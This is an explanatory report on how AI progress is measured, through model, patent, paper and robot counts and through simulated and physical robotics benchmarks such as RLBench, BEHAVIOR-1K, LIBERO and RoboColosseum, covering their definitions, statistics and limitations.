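# Measuring AI progress with robotics benchmarks, model counts, patents and publications

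## What these indicators count and who compiles them

Governments, researchers and forecasters use numerical indicators to track AI progress. The most common are scores on standard tests and counts of patents, scientific papers and newly released AI models. Indicators for robotics also include the number of robots working in factories. A few organisations compile most of these numbers, each with its own rules for what to count.

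AI capability, meaning what a system can do across the tasks people might give it, has no unit, and nobody can test a system on every task, so all of these indicators measure things that tend to accompany it. An *indicator* is a number that stands for something that can't be measured directly. Its *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure. Validity depends on how the indicator is used. A count of AI patents may be a fair guide to how eagerly firms seek legal protection for AI inventions but a poor guide to what their systems can do.

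### From inputs to deployment

Observers count things at different stages of AI development. The inputs are money, computing power and skilled staff, which researchers turn into papers, patents and models. Testers run the models on benchmarks, and some of the models, or machines that contain them, are eventually used in offices, homes and factories.

| Stage | What observers count | One unit of the count |
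|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Investment, training compute, researchers | A dollar, an arithmetic operation, a person |
| Research output | Papers, patents, models | A paper, an application or grant, a model |
| Measured performance | Benchmark scores | A task passed |
| Deployment | Firms that use AI, robots in service | A survey answer, a machine |

Of these indicators, benchmarks measure capability most directly, though they cover only the tasks their designers chose. The further a count is from the benchmark stage, the more factors other than capability can affect it. Spending can rise without systems improving, because a company paid more for the same chips or trained a large model that disappointed. Price, law and habit also affect whether people use a capable system.

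Some indicators cover more than one stage. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, part of the documentation of a large database of AI models, a model can qualify as notable for its citations, training cost, users or a record test score, among other grounds. Citations reflect research output, training cost reflects inputs, users reflect deployment and test scores reflect performance, so a count of notable models combines all four.

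*Training compute*, one of the inputs, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Records* counts both the first, general round of training and any later fine-tuning. Where developers publish no figure, Epoch's staff estimate one if they can. Their worked example is Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. One method multiplies 311.84 trillion operations per second, the processor's full speed, by 1,720,320 hours of processor time and by 40%, the share of full speed used, which gives about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The other multiplies 6 operations by 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by 2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text in the training data), which gives 8.4 × 10²³. The two estimates differ by about 9%, but Llama 2-70B is one of the best-documented models in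 the database. Epoch AI has a compute figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models on record.

A *patent application* is a request to a patent office for exclusive rights over an invention, and a *grant* is the office's later decision to give those rights. A count of applications therefore includes many inventions that an examiner will reject or has not yet reviewed. A *citation* is a reference in one paper or patent to an earlier one, and analysts use citations as a rough measure of influence.

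At the performance stage, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare systems. For robots, the usual score is a *success rate*, the share of attempts in which the system completes a task. This score depends on how the benchmark defines completion. If a robot folds a shirt neatly in six of ten attempts, its success rate is 60%, but a judge who also accepts crooked folds might score the same attempts at 80%. Many of the systems now under test are *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Testers can score a single foundation model on tasks as different as solving mathematics problems and using a computer desktop.

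Deployment figures come largely from surveys and suppliers' records. The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes its corporate adoption figures from an online survey by the consultancy McKinsey. According to the appendix of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), 1,993 people in 105 nations responded, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each nation's contribution to world GDP. Such a survey can establish that firms use AI, but it provides much less evidence of how well the AI works.

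### The compilers

The AI Index has tracked AI since 2017 (Lynch, *Inside the AI Index*, 2026). It covers all of these indicators, along with education, policy and public opinion. A steering committee of academics and industry figures directs it. Its members include people from Anthropic and Google, which build models whose scores appear in the report.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, catalogues AI models one at a time. Its staff find them through the news, leading laboratories' releases, benchmarks, literature reviews and older datasets. For each model, they record the developer, country, date, size and training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also sorts the models into subsets, such as "large-scale" models, which took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. It defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it was released, but in Epoch AI's list of data fields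 the cutoff is the top five. A count of frontier models from the downloaded data therefore depends on which definition was used to label them.

The main source for patents is PATSTAT, a database that the European Patent Office (EPO) builds for statistical work. The EPO's *Are you new to PATSTAT?* reports that it holds over 125 million patent applications from more than 100 countries and is updated twice a year. Patent offices around the world supply the records, according to the EPO's *PATSTAT*. Two other bodies help analysts identify the AI patents. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, runs the International Patent Classification, a system of codes for fields of technology, and has published work on which inventions count as AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy and research body of mostly rich countries,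 has published a vocabulary of AI terms. Stanford HAI uses the work of both for its patent counts. The OECD has also produced a manual on patent statistics, which the EPO lists among its reference works.

OpenAlex is an open catalogue of more than 260 million research publications, with their authors, institutions and citations. It is roughly the equivalent for papers of PATSTAT for patents. The AI Index team runs an automatic classifier on the catalogue's computer science publications to find those about AI.

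The International Federation of Robotics' *Global robot statistics* describes an annual survey in which suppliers report their industrial robots, directly or through national associations, by country, type, industry and application. The federation also publishes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 employees. Its *World Robotics 2025* (2025) uses "robots" as shorthand for multipurpose industrial robots. The total counts hardware, so an arm that repeats one programmed weld all day adds as much to it as an arm controlled by a learned model. A separate survey covers service robots, and the federation is now inviting makers of humanoid robots to take part in another.

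### Flows and totals, censuses and lists

A yearly *flow* is the number added in one year, and a *cumulative total* is the number added so far. Suppose a country releases 100 models in one year, 80 in the next and 60 in the third. The flow has fallen by 40% while the total has climbed from 100 to 240, so a writer could report either a decline or growth. Robots wear out, so their *operational stock*, the number still in service, grows with each year's installations and shrinks as old robots are scrapped.

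People often confuse the number added in a year with the running total. *Number of new factory robots worldwide doubled in ten years*, an article in the trade magazine All About Industries, says in its headline that the number of new robots doubled, but in a picture caption that the number of factory robots did. Better-resourced publications also mix the two. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the AI Index chapter on models, papers and patents, gives a "total number of stars" (users' bookmarks) for AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and explains only in a footnote that the figure covers the stars added in each year.

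The indicators also differ in coverage. A *census* tries to include every case, whereas a *curated list* includes only the cases that somebody judged worth including. Epoch AI's database is a curated list, and Stanford HAI warns that the notable models in it are "not a census". Epoch AI says its coverage is most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, probably worse for specialised fields such as audio generation, and quite sparse before 2010. The number of models in a curated list can rise because developers released more models or because the compilers searched more.

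The robot survey comes much closer to a census, since the International Federation of Robotics reports data from nearly all industrial robot suppliers worldwide. PATSTAT and OpenAlex resemble a census in that they collect records on a vast scale, regardless of an invention's or paper's importance. But to count AI patents or AI papers, an analyst must first apply a rule that separates AI from everything else. Two analysts using different rules on the same database can get different totals without either making an error. The publication counts in the AI Index are narrower still, as they cover only English-language papers within computer science.

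### How one decision reaches many reports

Much of the data in the AI Index comes from other organizations. Stanford HAI's website for *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says the Index "tracks, collates, distills, and visualizes" data, which is a fair description. The 2026 edition credits Epoch AI, GitHub, McKinsey, LinkedIn and three data firms (Lightcast, Quid and Zeki) for data. The staff run some analyses themselves, such as the counts of papers and patents, but they use databases that others maintain.

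Benchmark scores require the most caution. The staff take them from leaderboards, company papers, blog posts and product releases, so some are developers' own results rather than independent measurements. Stanford HAI states in the appendix that it assumes the companies' scores are accurate, but the report's co-chairs write at the front that "independent testing does not always confirm what developers report."

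Others then reprint the AI Index. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, carries a chart of AI models by region and credits both the AI Index and Epoch AI, which lets anyone reuse its data with credit. But definitions often get lost in reprinting. The newsletter's heading describes the figure as a cumulative number of models, while the sentence beneath it refers to new models, so readers can't tell which it is. Someone who sees the same count in a Stanford report and a bank's newsletter may also take it for two pieces of evidence, when both rely on the same few people at Epoch deciding what to put in a database. Epoch does publish its rules, so a critic who doubts the number can check them.

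### Three questions for every indicator

The same three questions are worth putting to each of these numbers, whoever compiled it.

The counts depend on how an AI patent or a notable model is defined, and also on smaller rules, such as how each item is assigned to a country. When Stanford HAI counts papers by country, a paper with authors in the United States and China adds one to each country's total. When it counts patents, it uses the country of the office that issued the earliest recorded grant. "China" therefore refers to where authors work in the paper chart and to a patent office in the patent chart, and readers comparing the two need to allow for that difference.

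Budgets, laws, incentives and record-keeping errors can all change these counts, even when capability stays the same. EPO's *Data Catalog PATSTAT Global Spring 2026* (2026) records that in one past edition a technical fault removed the applicant's name from a group of American patents, those published between 1833 and 2011 that named only an inventor. A count by applicant would have dropped in that edition without any change in inventors' activity. Model counts also change because Epoch keeps adding old models as its staff find them, so the yearly totals may differ from one edition of the AI Index to the next.

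The counts lag behind events by different amounts. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days of release, but obscure ones can take months. Papers and patents take longer, and the AI Index of April 2026 covers both only up to 2024. Citations take longer still, because other researchers have to read a paper, then write and publish their own, before the first citation can be counted. These delays cause *truncation*, an undercount of recent years because records, grants or citations have yet to come in. On a chart, truncation bends the end of the line downwards, which can look just like a slowdown in the field until the missing records arrive.

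## Robot benchmarks run in simulation

The two main robotics figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* are success rates of 89.4% on the RLBench benchmark and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K. In both tests, the robot, the room and the objects exist only in a *simulator*, a program that calculates how objects move and collide and draws what the robot's cameras would see. The software that controls the robot, called a *policy*, takes in camera images, usually with a written instruction, and outputs movements. Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), foundation models that turn images and an instruction into robot movements.

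### From a simulated table to a percentage

*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) has 100 hand-designed tasks, from reaching for a target to opening an oven and putting a tray in it. All the tasks use the same simulated scene, in which a Franka Panda, a one-armed research robot, is fixed to a wooden table under three lights. The scene runs in CoppeliaSim, a simulator then called V-REP. Each task has *variations*, which usually change the target object or its colour. Each variation can produce any number of *episodes*, single attempts that start with the objects in different positions.

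RLBench's simulator can produce unlimited demonstrations for a policy to learn from, without a human operator. Each task's designer marks the points that the gripper should pass through, and a program called a motion planner finds a path between them and moves the arm along it.

A few lines of code determine whether an attempt succeeded. When the task is to take the lid off a saucepan, the attempt passes if the gripper is holding the lid and a virtual sensor detects the lid. The code checks only those two conditions, so an attempt would pass even if the arm banged the lid against the pan on the way up.

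The AI Index figure covers 18 of the 100 tasks. The procedure comes from *Perceiver-Actor* (2022), which introduced a policy called PerAct. The researchers trained one policy on all 18 tasks, with 10 or 100 demonstrations per task, and tested it on 25 episodes per task, 450 in total. An episode scored 100 for complete success and 0 for anything less, and the published figure is the average. One extra success therefore raises a task's score by 4 points and the overall score by about 0.2 points.

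Several features of this procedure make the test easier than it sounds. The policy has only 25 steps to finish, but in each step it picks the next position for the gripper and the motion planner gets it there. The demonstrations contain between 2 and 17 such positions. The objects are the same in training and testing, though their positions are new. The instructions come from templates listed in *RVT* (2023), such as "turn tap" or "close the jar" with a colour filled in. Block stacking accounts for 60 of the 249 variations.

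LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, and BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of household activities, follow the same routine with different numbers.

| | RLBench (18 tasks) | LIBERO | BEHAVIOR Challenge 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 | 40 | 50 |
| Attempts per task | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| Attempts in all | 450 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Credit | All or nothing | All or nothing | All or nothing, plus a partial-credit score |
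| Leading success rate | 93.7% | 98.6% | 12.4% |

### The system behind the 89.4%

EquAct, a policy from Northeastern University in Boston, scored the 89.4%. Stanford HAI names it as the leader on the 18 tasks as of January 2026, ahead of SAM2Act at 86.8%. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2025) published the result in *EquAct* in May 2025. They designed the policy so that its chosen movement rotates or shifts with the scene, which means it doesn't have to learn every orientation separately.

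EquAct averaged 89.4% across 18 tasks, scoring 100% on six of them but only 68% on two, screwing in a light bulb and stacking cups. That average comes from the easiest of three settings, in which the policy was trained on 100 demonstrations per task. With 10 demonstrations per task, the same design averaged 60.1% on the same tasks, so the result depends heavily on the number of demonstrations. The average fell to 53.3% when the objects could also start tilted at any angle instead of flat on the table.

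EquAct leads SAM2Act by only 2.6 points, or about 12 episodes in 450. With 450 episodes, EquAct's average has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way from chance alone. The researchers may have run more episodes than that, because they report 78% on opening a drawer, which is impossible with 25 episodes (19 successes make 76% and 20 make 80%). Some of the scores are presumably averages over repeated runs.

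By August 2026 the figure was out of date. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) reports 93.7% on the same 18 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across five runs. Its comparison table leaves out EquAct and lists SAM2Act as the previous best. Stanford HAI's staff gather scores from papers and leaderboards, so which model they name as the leader depends partly on which papers they have read.

Even so, progress on the test has been large. Stanford HAI puts the best score in 2022 at about 48%. PerAct put a peg in a hole in 5.6% of attempts, while BridgeVLA++ succeeds in 99.2%. The simulator and the tasks haven't changed much, so policies have become better at precise placement, at least when they have 100 demonstrations and a motion planner.

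RLBench results can come from different sets of tasks and different test setups. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) uses 10 tasks and a single front camera, with three runs of 100 episodes per task. *Learning Geometrically-Grounded Amodal 3D Representations for View-Generalizable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses 12 tasks that the researchers describe as highly challenging, and its best policy averages 44.2%. RLBench scores of 44% and 94% from the same year therefore don't show that one policy was half as good as the other, because the tests were different.

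### BEHAVIOR-1K and its partial credit

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a survey to choose most of the tasks in *BEHAVIOR-1K*. They took around 2,000 activities from time-use studies and how-to articles and asked 1,461 people in the United States which ones they would like a robot to do. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. The researchers kept the 909 most wanted activities and added 91 from an earlier version of the benchmark.

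They then built a simulator, OmniGibson, on top of Nvidia's graphics and physics software. It includes 50 scenes, such as houses, offices and restaurants, and more than 9,000 object models. It simulates liquids and cloth, and it tracks properties such as temperature and wetness with simple rules. For example, food gets warmer when it is next to a switched-on heat source. Members of the public wrote the goal of each activity as a list of logical conditions, such as the food being cooked and on top of a plate. The simulator checks these conditions against the state of every object.

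The 12.4% comes from a 2025 competition held with the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. According to BEHAVIOR's *call for participation* (2025), the competition used 50 of the 1,000 activities, each of which combines dozens of sub-goals and skills. The robot has to find its way between rooms and use two arms. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives the winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, a full-task success rate of 11.2% on the public validation set and 12.4% on the held-out test. The team's account, *winning behavior 1k challenge*, mentions 10 trials per task. If all 50 tasks had 10 trials, the winner succeeded in 62 of 500 and Comet, the runner-up from Nvidia, in 57.

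The organisers rank teams by a different number, the *Q-score*, which is the fraction of a task's sub-goals that the robot completed. When a goal can be met in more than one way, the score uses the way the robot came closest to completing. If a robot has to put four cups in a cupboard and puts away three, its Q-score is 0.75 and its full-task success is 0. The winning team's average Q-score was 0.26.

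Every complete success has a Q-score of 1, so successes contribute 12.4 of the winner's 26 points. The other 13.6 come from the 87.6% of attempts that failed. These achieved about 16% of their sub-goals on average, so most weren't near misses. The second and third teams, Comet and SimpleAI Robot, had similar rates of full success (11.4% and 10.8%) but very different Q-scores (25.1% and 15.9%), because SimpleAI's robot achieved much less in the attempts it didn't finish.

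A later edition of the challenge will be hard to compare with the first. According to BEHAVIOR, it has 100 tasks, twice as many as before, with four new scenes and 20,000 demonstrations recorded by human operators. The demonstrations total 1,950 hours, an average of nearly six minutes each.

### "Real household tasks"

In the highlights of the AI Index, Stanford HAI compares two robot success rates that both come from simulation, but it attributes only one of them, the 89.4% on RLBench, to simulation. It presents the other as a real-world result, writing that "Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks", and describes a wide gap between predictable lab settings and unpredictable homes. The 12% comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, which Li and colleagues call a "simulation benchmark" in the first sentence of their paper. The AI Index also calls it that, 44 pages after the highlight.

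Both sides of the comparison are simulated, so it can't support a conclusion about simulation and reality. The tasks could be called "real" because real people asked for them, but most readers of the highlight will take it to mean that someone tried robots in houses and they failed seven times out of eight.

The difference between the tasks better explains the gap in scores. In RLBench, an arm fixed to a table does one short job, while in BEHAVIOR-1K, a two-armed robot on wheels does many jobs in a row across several rooms. Scores vary just as widely within simulation when only the tasks change. The base version of BridgeVLA, which has no memory of what it has already done, scores 90.5% on the 18 RLBench tasks but 18.9% on RMBench, which has nine simulated two-armed tasks that require remembering earlier events. Adding memory raises its RMBench score to 96.0%.

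Task length alone could also produce a large gap in success rates. If an activity has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole activity succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.894, the RLBench figure, the success rate is 13.3% for 18 steps and 11.9% for 19. So if a robot performed each step of a household chore as reliably as EquAct performs an RLBench task, its success rate would fall to the BEHAVIOR-1K figure after about 19 steps.

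This illustration does not explain the result. It takes *p* from a different policy on a different robot and treats a whole RLBench task as one step. Steps are also rarely independent. After a robot knocks over a cup, the next step is harder, but a robot that notices the mistake can try again. The value of *p* varies between tasks too. Robot Learning Collective found that its policy had nearly solved some activities but failed others in all ten trials.

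The Q-score provides a rough check. If each of the 19 steps were a sub-goal and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete 39% of the sub-goals on average. The winning team completed 26%. Either the robot failed earlier than the simple chain predicts, or the sub-goals tend to come late in each sequence of steps. The second explanation is plausible because the robot may get no credit for fetching a plate and carrying it across the kitchen until the plate is in its place.

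### LIBERO, a saturated benchmark

LIBERO, a benchmark from 2023, has four groups of ten tasks, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *Libra-VLA* (2026) lists some of the instructions, such as "Pick up the orange juice and place it in the basket". *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 487 of 500 attempts in Spatial, 500 in Object, 488 in Goal and 460 in Long, for an overall score of 1,935 out of 2,000, or 96.75%.

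That result is now ordinary. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists recent policies at 97.1%, 97.9%, about 98% and 98.6%. The difference between the lowest and highest of these scores is 30 attempts in 2,000. LIBERO is *saturated*, meaning that the best scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. The same has happened to many tests for language models. Some of the top policies had no previous training on robot data, while others had a great deal, so LIBERO scores can't be used to judge whether such training is worthwhile.

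A near-perfect score on LIBERO would still be meaningful if the tasks demanded much of the policy, but copying demonstrations appears to be enough for most of them. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tested a program that has no trained policy. It compares what the robot currently sees with a store of demonstrations, finds the closest matches and replays the short run of movements that came next. It succeeds in 91.7% of LIBERO attempts. They also examined nine publicly available VLAs and found that the models' movements stay close to the demonstrations.

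### What happens when the scene changes

Researchers have responded by changing the scenes after training while keeping the policy the same. They make changes that a person would hardly notice or would easily cope with.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) moves the objects, among other changes. According to the survey, the well-known VLAs OpenVLA and π0 score above 90% on standard LIBERO but drop to 0% when the objects are moved slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, still scores 38% on one group of tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set", because the training and test scenes are nearly identical.

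*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies more factors, in smaller and more systematic steps. It has 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, each changing one of seven factors, according to *DIVA* (2026). Under the official rules, a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each version once. ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on the standard test, and the table shows its results on five of the seven factors.

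| Factor | What changes | Versions | ABot-M0 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | Initial position of the arm | 1,550 | 60.8% |
| Camera | Position, angle or field of view | 1,599 | 65.7% |
| Wording | "Pick up" becomes "grasp", for example | 1,537 | 83.9% |
| Background | Textures of the scene and surfaces | 1,076 | 94.1% |
| Lighting | Intensity, direction, colour or shadows | 1,142 | 94.9% |

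Success averages about 85% across the other two factors, sensor noise and object layout, and 80.0% across all versions. *RoboSeed* warns that the factors aren't equally severe, so the ranking partly reflects how far the designers chose to move the camera or dim the lights. Earlier policies did much worse. The survey reports that changing the camera or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and that many models largely ignored the instruction. Such models can score well on reworded instructions simply because the wording has little effect on what they do.

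Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, and 84.6% for π0.5. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy, compared with 98.2% on standard LIBERO. Some policies with high averages still have severe weaknesses. The ΔWAM policy scores 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose but 60.9% when the camera moves. The policy introduced in the first paper falls from 88.6% to 9.8% under camera changes, although its average ranks fourth of fourteen.

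There is strong evidence that the older models memorised the layout, because a policy that had learned to look for the bowl and reach towards it wouldn't go from 90% to zero when someone nudged the bowl. The camera results are more ambiguous. LIBERO-Plus traces those failures to errors in locating objects from a new viewpoint. A policy trained with one fixed camera has learned where to move the arm for a given spot in the image, and this is no longer correct when the camera moves. That is a serious limitation, but it need not involve memorising where objects are.

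RLBench also has a perturbed version, COLOSSEUM, where moving the camera matters much less. *BridgeVLA++* trained and tested a policy called RVT-2, which scored 68.8% on the unaltered tasks and 64.4% with the camera moved. RVT-2 combines images from depth cameras into a three-dimensional model of the scene and redraws it from fixed angles, which presumably makes it less sensitive to the camera's position. No single change lowered its score below 53%. All twelve changes together lowered it to 15.6%, slightly above the 11% that would result if each change reduced the score by the same proportion as it did alone. The paper's own model, BridgeVLA++, scored 38.9% on the same combined test, far below its 93.7% on the 18 standard tasks. The combined score is arguably the more relevant one, because a real kitchen differs from the training data in many ways at once.

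LIBERO-Plus does not fully fix LIBERO. A policy can withstand the changes it introduces without being able to do anything new, provided the policy can still recognise which demonstration applies. Among the policies that Grachev and colleagues tested, their own retrieval program, which only replays demonstrations, had the smallest drop on LIBERO-Plus. *Libra-VLA* describes a LIBERO-Plus dataset of 14,347 episodes, and a team that trained on altered scenes would no longer be taking the test that the official rules define. Researchers also keep producing new variants. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) cites two more from 2026, LIBERO-X and LIBERO-Para, the second of which focuses on paraphrased instructions.

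### How far simulated scores carry over to physical robots

None of these experiments would have been practical with physical robots. Somebody would have had to reset a table 10,030 times for each policy, with the lamp or the camera in exactly the right place. In a simulator, every laboratory can use the same starting scenes, nothing breaks, and a researcher can change the lighting while holding everything else constant. James and colleagues chose simulation because laboratories have different robot set-ups, which makes physical results hard to reproduce. They accepted the risk of "solutions that may not run as well in the real-world" and did not claim that the physics or images were fully realistic.

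The direct way to measure that risk is to run the same policies on matching tasks in both settings and check whether the scores rise and fall together. Zhu and colleagues ran a looser test, in which the physical tasks differed from the simulated ones. They trained EquAct and a rival policy, 3D Diffuser Actor, on four physical tasks, including plucking a flower and installing a toilet roll, and tested each policy ten times per task. EquAct succeeded in 65% of attempts and the rival in 12.5%. In the hardest simulated setting, the scores had been 53.3% and 37.9%. The order was the same, but that would happen half the time by chance. The gap also grew from 15 points to more than 50, so the simulated scores gave little indication of how badly the rival would do on the physical tasks.

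PerAct did better on a physical robot than in simulation at some tasks and worse at others. Its developers trained it on seven physical tasks, three of which resemble tasks in RLBench, with 5 to 10 demonstrations of each. In simulation, with 10 demonstrations, PerAct succeeded in 12% of attempts at stacking blocks and 16% of attempts at putting an item in a drawer. The physical robot succeeded in 40% of attempts at both. On sweeping, the simulated robot succeeded in 72% of attempts, while the physical one succeeded once in five attempts (20%). Block stacking alone has 60 variations in RLBench, whereas the seven physical tasks had 18 in total, and a narrow test on a physical robot can be easier than a broad one in simulation.

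In an initial study for BEHAVIOR-1K, Li and colleagues transferred what a robot had learned in a simulated apartment to the real apartment on which the simulation was modelled. The study predates the 2025 challenge, so it doesn't show how well the winning policy would work in a real house. A robot might fail in OmniGibson because its policy is poor or because a simulated towel doesn't fold like a real one, and the 12.4% figure doesn't separate these causes.

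## Tests on physical robots and counts of installed robots

A trial on a physical robot doesn't depend on a simulator getting the physics right. But physical trials are slow and equipment differs between laboratories, so a published success rate is often based on ten or twenty attempts at a task the developer chose. Since 2025, several groups have designed larger tests with better controls. Factories now install more than 600,000 industrial robots a year, but that total reflects what manufacturers are building far more than what robots have learned to do.

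### Why physical results are hard to compare

A robot's success rate depends on its arm, cameras and surroundings as well as its policy. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even nominally identical tasks can differ in object placement, camera set-up, lighting and the objects' physical properties. If one laboratory reports 80% on putting a mug on a coaster and another reports 60%, the second may have used a heavier mug rather than a worse policy.

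In tests on physical robots, a person also has to reset the scene after each attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the blog itcanthink, notes that tests of language models don't require this work. If each attempt and reset takes three minutes, 1,000 trials take 50 hours of a person's time, and the robot may break down before they are finished.

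The developer often decides how hard the test is. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), says that absolute success rates "can easily be shifted up or down", for example by varying the objects' starting positions more or by collecting more demonstrations. The team aimed for tasks on which policies would succeed about half the time, because a task that all policies pass or all fail doesn't show which policy is better. Another team could run the same policies on easier versions of the tasks and accurately report a 90% success rate.

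### How much ten trials can establish

Suppose a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts. Its observed success rate is 90%, but a somewhat worse or better robot could easily have had the same result by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with the result. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

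The Wilson interval is a common choice for success rates because it works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With an observed rate *p*, *n* attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine successes in ten, the middle of the interval is 78.9% and each end lies 19.3 points away.

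| Successes | Attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 | 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 | 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A rival robot that succeeds in six of ten attempts has an interval from 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the winner's, so ten trials each are weak evidence that the winner is better. For larger samples, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials, which makes precise estimates hard to get on physical hardware.

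The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same. It doesn't account for a gripper that wears out over the afternoon, a developer who tried six tasks and published the best four, or luck in training. The Toyota team warns that its uncertainty estimates apply to the particular trained copy of each policy, and that a second copy from the same training recipe might do better or worse.

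### Blind trials at Toyota

The Toyota team tested whether it helps to train a policy on many tasks before specialising it in one. It trained *large behavior models*, its name for such multitask policies, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from more than 500 of its own tasks and from public datasets. It compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The tasks ranged from simply placing objects to coring an apple and installing a bicycle's brake rotor.

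The study included 1,800 physical trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The trials were randomised and blind, which prevents researchers' hopes from influencing the set-up or scoring. The team also controlled the starting positions. For longer tasks, staff filled in a checklist of intermediate steps, and the team checked how reliably they filled it in.

On physical tasks included in the multitask training, the specialised multitask policy beat the single-task policy by a statistically significant margin in two of three cases under normal conditions and two of five under changed conditions. Without specialisation, the multitask policy was significantly worse than the single-task policy in three of eight comparisons on physical tasks, and the other five were inconclusive. Even with 50 trials, the interval around a 50% success rate extends about 13 percentage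 points either way, so some of the inconclusive comparisons may hide real differences.

After the trials, the team found a mistake in how it had scaled the training data, which may have worsened the unspecialised policy's results. In simulation, a researcher could fix such a mistake and rerun the test overnight, but testing a new version of the policy on physical robots takes hundreds of new trials.

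The study also had an unexpected result that came from a scoring rule. Policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the physical robot than in simulation, even though the simulator is the more predictable setting. The simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time limit, whereas a human operator decided when to stop the physical robot. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the physical attempts, the success rate fell to a similar level.

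### Comparisons across laboratories

Toyota's approach works within one organisation. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed for many laboratories, in which conditions have to match only within a pair of attempts, not between laboratories.

A volunteer evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives two network addresses that don't identify the policies. The evaluator arranges any scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies one after the other from nearly the same starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing. All evaluators use the DROID robot platform, which has a Franka arm and standard cameras on a movable table.

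In RoboArena, evaluators at seven institutions made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts, and ranked the policies by average progress. The pairwise ranking was closer to this reference ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena because the reference ranking uses the same scenes and tasks as the pairwise comparisons and includes their results, while the conventional test used different tasks.

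RoboArena also can't show the effect of moving the camera alone, because evaluators choose their own scenes. Atreya and colleagues had not tested how well it withstands dishonest evaluators, and evaluators' conduct soon became a practical concern. According to itcanthink, some teams that volunteered to compare policies often didn't complete their assigned evaluations. If evaluators drop comparisons that are going badly for a policy they favour, the ranking becomes biased even though they never see the policies' names.

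A pairwise ranking also doesn't show how well each policy performs in absolute terms. The best of seven policies could still fail most of the time, so the progress scores are worth reading alongside the ranks.

### RoboColosseum and other shared test sites

In September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran a much larger version of this test, employing up to 30 full-time operators instead of using volunteers. The operators carried out 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and libraries and food courts. They used four types of robot: the cheap SO-101 arm, the Franka arm, a two-armed robot called Bimanual-YAM, and the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid.

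The robots ran eight AI systems. Five were vision-language-action models, and the other three were general-purpose models that people mostly use for text and code: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

Nguyen and colleagues rank the systems with a Rasch model, which Georg Rasch introduced in 1960 for analysing intelligence and attainment tests. It gives each policy an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and sets the probability of success at 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)). A policy succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 12% of the time when the task is two units harder, and 88% of the time when it is two units easier. The model estimates ability and difficulty together, so a policy doesn't rank lower because it happened to get hard tasks. This matters because each of the 5,699 comparisons used its own task. The operators' difficulty ratings, from 1 to 10, serve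 as a starting estimate for β.

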